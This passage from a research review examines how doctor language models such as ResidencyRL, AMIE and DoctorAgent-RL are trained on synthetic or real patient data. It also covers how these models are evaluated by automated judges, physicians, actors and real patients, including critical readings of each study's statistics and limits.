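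Most doctor models are not in a loop like this. In ResidencyRL, a fixed model generates the cases once, and the doctor model never writes cases for its successor. AMIE's self-play comes closer, because its developers repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own revised dialogues. They supplied the list of conditions from outside the loop, so a rare disease could not drop off the list, but unusual ways of describing it could still disappear from the dialogues.

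The loop could also form without anyone planning it. Note2Chat built its cases from hospital notes, and according to He and colleagues, 31.5% of American hospitals had introduced generative AI into clinical work. If AI-drafted notes leave out unusual details, simulated patients built from those notes will lack them too.

### Synthetic and real records compared

To compare synthetic with real training data, Lai and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the generated records from *Patient-Zero* and another, under the same settings, on real clinical records. They then tested both versions on 200 exam questions from MedQA and 200 from the medical part of MMLU.

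| Training data | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 69.5% |
| Real records | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Synthetic records | 85.0% | 83.0% |

The version trained on synthetic data answered three more questions correctly on MedQA and five fewer on MMLU. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and a test of this size could also miss a true difference of five percentage points. Lai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two kinds of data were similarly useful for this purpose.

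But neither version had to question a patient, so the result doesn't show whether synthetic patients teach a doctor model to ask the right questions. Both kinds of records also raised the MedQA score by more than 20 points. Much of that gain may have come from practice in medical reasoning, which either set could provide.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge an "idealization bias" in their synthetic records, which are cleaner and more logical than real ones. They do not know how this bias affects a model later used on messy data, or what ratio of synthetic to real data works best.

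Synthetic data did worse in a test on real patients' X-rays. He et al. trained one program to recognise diseases from 5,000 real images and another from 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on 500 real images. They measured performance with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The program trained on synthetic images scored 0.13 lower than the one trained on real images for lung lesions, and 0.08 lower for both fractures and fluid around the lungs. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement. Images are very different from conversations, but the contrast with *Patient-Zero* shows how much conclusions about synthetic data can depend on the test.

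### What synthetic patients can add

Without synthetic patients, the training transcripts often include almost no emergencies. If a dangerous condition accounts for one consultation in 10,000, a collection the size of AMIE's, with about 99,000 transcripts, would contain around ten examples. Some would be useless for training because the doctor missed the condition and recorded the wrong diagnosis. A generator can produce hundreds of examples with a known answer, including patients who play down a heart attack or conceal abuse. In Murphy and Saenz's experiment, the model never chose emergency treatment after SFT without high-risk examples.

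Training on synthetic cases may also teach models a general way of questioning patients. Feng and colleagues found negligible differences between DoctorAgent-RL's results on diseases included in its training and its results on other diseases. Liévin and colleagues tested ResidencyRL on 300 cancer cases written by specialists, although its training had included no cancer care. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one in 42.9% of cases and lower in 18.6%. The difference was not significant for safety and urgency. The test used the same type of simulated patient as the training, and a Gemini judge, so it shows transfer to new diseases but does not test transfer to new kinds of patient.

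These are good reasons to include synthetic emergencies, though the benefit of the difficult cases remains unproven. Liévin and colleagues write that the adversarial cases "coincide with" fewer missed red flags, but they would have to train a second model without those cases to show that they caused the improvement. Studies of model collapse do not refute the argument for including emergencies, because they concern rare cases that vanish from generation to generation, not ones that a developer adds deliberately. The best approach is probably to use synthetic patients for variety and human data to keep their behaviour and frequency realistic.

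### A decisive comparison

The experiment by Suh and colleagues is a good model for a medical one. Each version of the doctor model would start from the same language model and have the same reward, judge and number of practice consultations. To separate the effect of patients' helpfulness from that of case mix, a developer could train four versions, one for each combination of patient style (forthcoming or realistically vague) and case mix (diseases at clinic rates or with extra emergencies). Other versions could use a different model family to write the cases, or real consultations for part of the training. Each version would need several training runs, because results can vary widely between runs.

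The test would have to use people. Actors could present the same hidden case to every version of the model, and testing with real patients could then show whether the differences persist. Physicians who don't know which version produced each conversation would count correct diagnoses, missed red flags, needless referrals and unhelpful questions. Counting needless referrals is essential because a model that learned from too many emergencies would otherwise look safer than it is.

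Such a test would be large. Suppose better training data reduced the share of high-risk consultations with missed red flags from 30% to 20%. Researchers would need about 290 high-risk consultations for each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 2% of ordinary patients were high-risk, each version would need about 14,500 consultations, so actors would have to play most of the high-risk patients.

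## Tests with physicians and real patients

People can help test a doctor model in three ways. Physicians can rate its consultations with simulated patients, volunteers or actors can consult it while pretending to be ill, and patients can consult it about their own illness. The last two designs are more realistic, but researchers who use them usually test one finished system without comparing it with the untrained model.

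Unless a study also tests the untrained model, nobody can tell how much of a good result is due to the training. A system that diagnoses 70% of its patients correctly might have done as well before training, or with better instructions alone.

### Physicians compare two versions of one model

A blinded comparison by Liévin and colleagues provides the clearest evidence from physicians on the effect of training. Clinicians designed 299 cases, ranging from routine complaints to conditions that need a specialist, and talked to a Gemini-based simulated patient to decide how each patient should behave. ResidencyRL and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it started from, then held consultations with the same simulated patients. Both used the same framework of instructions, tools and stages. Experts had tuned it for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so any advantage from the framework should have gone to that model.

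Board-certified physicians read pairs of consultations from 100 of the cases without knowing which model had produced each one. The researchers excluded three cases because of faults in the simulation. The table shows how often the physicians preferred the trained model and their average preference on a scale from −2 (untrained model much better) to +2 (trained model much better), with 95% confidence intervals.

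| Aspect | Preferred the trained model | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | +1.21 [1.01, 1.39] |
| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | +1.42 [1.26, 1.57] |
| Suitability of the management plan | 75.3% | +0.93 [0.76, 1.08] |
| Diagnosis | 66.0% | +0.89 [0.70, 1.07] |
| Naturalness | 47.4% | +0.56 [0.41, 0.70] |
| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | +0.53 [0.36, 0.69] |
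| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | +0.33 [0.16, 0.49] |
| Absence of invented information | not given | +0.07 [−0.06, 0.21] |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The physicians saw no difference in invented information in 77.3% of cases and no difference in the safety of the plan in 54.6%.

In one case, a 43-year-old woman demanded exploratory surgery to drain a fistula, an abnormal passage between organs. Six hospitals had already refused to operate. The untrained model accepted her account, never asked whether she could be pregnant, and recorded a fistula or abscess as a main diagnosis. The trained model questioned her until she admitted there was no fistula. It also kept asking about pregnancy after she had avoided the question several times, which a reviewing physician praised as a critical safety check.

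Because both models used the same framework and were tested on the same patients, the physicians' preference is good evidence that the training improved the consultations. The comparison tests the cases, simulated patients, reward and GRPO together, so it does not isolate the effect of GRPO. The test patients were also simulated, although clinicians judged 99 of the 100 cases realistic.

None of the eight aspects covers whether a consultation took longer than necessary. A physician reading a finished transcript loses little time to an extra question and can see what it uncovered, but the same question could delay treatment for a patient with a narrowing airway. The 90.7% is therefore strong evidence of thoroughness, but not of stopping at the right time.

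Oncologists compared the two models blind in 100 consultations about cancer, which the training had not covered. They judged that the trained model took more targeted histories, identified red flags earlier and asked more systematically about family and genetic risks. However, it often asked several questions at once, a fault that the preference scores do not reveal. This could overwhelm someone who has just heard that they may have cancer and make their answers less complete. The reward may have encouraged this, because its length penalty counts turns rather than questions. The simulated patient is meant to answer only the first of several questions, but this rule evidently did not stop the model from asking them together.

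### Where the judge and the physicians disagree

The physicians' preferences also provide a check on the automated judge. The judge's scores favoured the trained model by a median of 0.61 points in the 85 cases where the physicians preferred it, and still favoured it by a median of 0.31 points in the 12 cases where they did not.

The judge's score differences were larger when physicians also saw an improvement, but a developer who relied on the judge alone could mistake a gain of 0.3 points for progress that physicians would notice.

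Part of the 0.31 may reflect a real advantage rather than bias, though. The judge's figure averages three consultations per case, while the physicians compared a single pair. If the trained model is usually better but happened to do badly in the pair the physicians read, the average can correctly favour it even though the physicians did not. With only 12 such cases, the size of the bias is uncertain.

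The judge can also miss differences that physicians see. Before training, it gave the model's diagnoses an average score of 4.98 out of 5, which left almost no room for improvement, but the physicians preferred the trained model's diagnosis in two-thirds of the cases.

The human ratings of DoctorAgent-RL are weaker evidence about the effects of its training. Feng and colleagues had evaluators score consultations from 100 simulated cases without telling them which model had produced each one. DoctorAgent-RL received the highest marks for diagnosis, quality of questions and coverage of the relevant information. It beat the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to diagnose without asking anything, so the two training stages together probably helped. But Feng and colleagues describe no human ratings of a version with SFT alone, which would be needed to isolate the effect of GRPO. Their scoring also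 penalised models for asking more than one question per turn, a rule that had applied to DoctorAgent-RL throughout its training.

### Accuracy and preference in infertility care

Automated scores and physicians' judgements can differ on which training method is better, as well as on individual cases. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* compared SFT, DPO and GRPO using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Sichuan, China. The model received each patient's details at the start, including hormone levels, an ultrasound report and the medical history, and asked no questions, so this was not a study of dialogue. The model then explained its reasoning and gave the type of infertility, a diagnosis, a treatment, a regimen for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose.

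Physicians rated 100 cases without knowing where the answers came from. They saw only the SFT and GRPO versions, along with the treatment plan the patient's own physician had chosen.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on infertility type, treatment and regimen | 76.7% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Physicians' rating of reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.17 | not rated | 4.08 |
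| Physicians' rating of feasibility (1 to 5) | 4.21 | not rated | 4.09 |
| Invented or irrelevant content | 18.6% | not rated | 15.0% |
| Physicians' first choice | 51.2% | not rated | 26.2% |

GRPO was slightly more accurate by the automated measures, but physicians chose the SFT version about twice as often. The researchers think this is because the reward covered the type of infertility, the treatment, the regimen and the dose, but not the reasoning behind them. Training could therefore make the explanations worse without lowering the reward. SFT had taught the model to imitate complete explanations, which a language model had written from six examples curated by expert physicians.

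Errors in identifying patients who needed ICSI may also have lowered the physicians' ratings, though the study did not test this. In standard IVF, the laboratory puts eggs and sperm together; in ICSI, it injects a single sperm into each egg, often because the sperm are too few or too weak. A plan for standard IVF may therefore not be feasible for a couple who need ICSI. With GRPO, the model identified 54.2% of the patients who had received standard ICSI, down from 63.5% with SFT. For standard IVF, the share rose from 86.5% to 91.7%.

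"Paradox" is a strong word for these results. Average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point, and the researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance. The differences in reasoning and feasibility were significant but only about a tenth of a point. The physicians' first choices differed much more, but they are hard to interpret because physicians chose the original treatment plan least often, in 22.7% of comparisons. The physicians may have been responding partly to the quality of each answer's explanation. The researchers did not follow patients to find out which plans would have led to more pregnancies.

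DPO cut the share of answers that contained at least one correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 41.3%. The researchers attribute the drop to the long answers, because the two answers in a pair shared much of their text. Likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found to be worse for pairs of similar replies, may also have contributed. Another possible factor is that the researchers always preferred the answer based on the record and rejected the SFT model's own answer, even in the 300 cases (out of 1,678) where the model had chosen the right treatment and regimen.

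Physicians judged GRPO negatively in the infertility study but judged ResidencyRL very positively. The difference in rewards could explain this, since ResidencyRL's reward covered the history, communication and notes as well as the final decisions. The starting models also differed, because GRPO in the infertility study had to improve on a model already trained to imitate thousands of good explanations, whereas ResidencyRL started from a general model.

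### People who pretend to be ill

Unlike real patients, actors can present the same case afresh to a doctor model and to a physician. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* used 149 cases from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Actors consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order. The actors and specialist physicians then rated both. According to Liévin and colleagues, AMIE matched the physicians in history taking, communication and diagnosis.

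This comparison was between physicians and the finished AMIE system, so it does not isolate the effect of self-play training. Most physicians are also not used to working by text chat, and according to the study, its results do not represent usual practice. Actors who have rehearsed a case may describe it more fully than a sick person would.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 members of the public in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to decide how urgently to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

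When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of urgency, which was right 43% of the time overall.

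Information was therefore lost in both directions, from participant to model and from model to participant. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor model that takes a good history should reduce the loss from participant to model by asking for what the patient left out.

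Asking better questions would do much less to reduce the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only about a third were relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Most rewards for doctor models score the model's diagnosis or plan, not what the patient understands or does afterwards. For example, ResidencyRL put the instruction to stop lisinopril only in its plan for the clinician and did not tell the woman with swollen lips.

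Bean and colleagues also replaced every participant with a simulated one. The models scored better with the simulated users than with people, and the simulated results varied less realistically and were only weakly correlated with the human results. The weak correlation is the more serious problem for developers, because the model or scenario that does best in simulation may not do best with people. If simulation only raised every model's score by the same amount, developers could still choose the best model. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were also largely unrelated to the results with participants.

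The experiment is a limited measure of the simulation gap for doctor models because the participants were not ill and had little at stake, and the three models were general chatbots from 2024 that had not been trained specifically to take patient histories. A model trained to question patients might lose less information. The study did not vary training, so it cannot show whether DPO or GRPO would help. It shows, however, that success with simulated users is poor evidence of success with the public.

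### Twenty patients online

Feng and colleagues tested DoctorAgent-RL, a model trained with GRPO, with 20 real patients who consulted it online about their own health. The patients ranged from their twenties to their eighties and had 15 common types of disease between them. Professional evaluators scored the conversations, and the model's diagnosis exactly matched the reference diagnosis in 14 of the 20 cases (70%).

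With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. At the lower end, the model would be wrong about as often as it was right. The trial also had no comparison group. Testing the untrained Qwen2.5-7B or the version with SFT alone on similar patients would have given some evidence about the effect of the training, but the 70% describes only the finished system.

Feng and colleagues' claim that the trial successfully bridged the gap between simulation and reality is too strong. Measuring that gap would have required the same score for similar cases in both settings. Their main score with simulated patients combines diagnosis with recommendations and gives partial credit, so it cannot be compared with a rate of exact matches. The real patients may also have had easier conditions than the simulated ones.

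The study's claim that DoctorAgent-RL does about equally well on diseases it was trained on and diseases it was not also appears to rest on these 20 patients. If ten patients fell into each group and the model diagnosed seven correctly in both, the true difference between the groups could still be as large as 40 percentage points in either direction. The trial is also too small to provide much evidence about emergencies. If the model made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 20, there would be a 36% chance that no such mistake occurred in the trial.

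### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE as part of patients' care. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with it up to five days before their appointments. A physician watched each conversation on a shared screen and could stop it. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, and the patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary.

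Despite the shared name, this version of AMIE had not learned from self-play. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning, and the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because of delays. Instructions guided the model through five stages, from the opening complaint to the end of the conversation, while it kept notes on possible diagnoses and missing information. The researchers used advice from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients to refine these instructions, but not the model itself. The study provides evidence about a finished system, but none about SFT, DPO or GRPO as ways to train a doctor model.

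Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Three physicians reviewed each patient's records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and somewhere on its list of up to seven in 90%. The 56% can't be compared directly with DoctorAgent-RL's 70%, because the two studies used different patients, diseases and standards for a correct diagnosis.

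Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and suitability of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. A study of 98 patients could be too small to detect a modest difference, so these results do not prove that AMIE was as good as the clinicians.

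The comparison also gave each side some advantages. The clinicians could examine their patients, which AMIE could not, and could read AMIE's transcript before deciding. AMIE's suggestions may have influenced some of the final diagnoses against which the researchers judged it. This is most likely in the 52 cases where no test confirmed the diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases, but that could also be because they were simpler illnesses that needed no test.

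The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. They stepped in with comments three times. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. The first two concerned safety checks that a doctor model should make itself.

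The study was not designed to test how AMIE handles emergencies, because clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. They would probably have sent the woman with swollen lips to hospital instead. Participants also needed a computer, a single main complaint and English listed as their primary language in the clinic's records, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. More than half said they were extremely confident filling out medical forms. The study therefore probably under-represented people who struggle to describe their symptoms, and simulated patients are probably least realistic when they imitate such people.

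Even in this selected group, real patients did things that simulators seldom reproduce. Two people who had started a conversation wanted help with something other than the complaint in their booking, one with a concern related to pregnancy and the other with mental health. The researchers excluded both because the study did not cover those subjects. In most simulators, the opening complaint and the diagnosis come from the same written case, so the doctor model rarely has to find out whether it is discussing the right problem.
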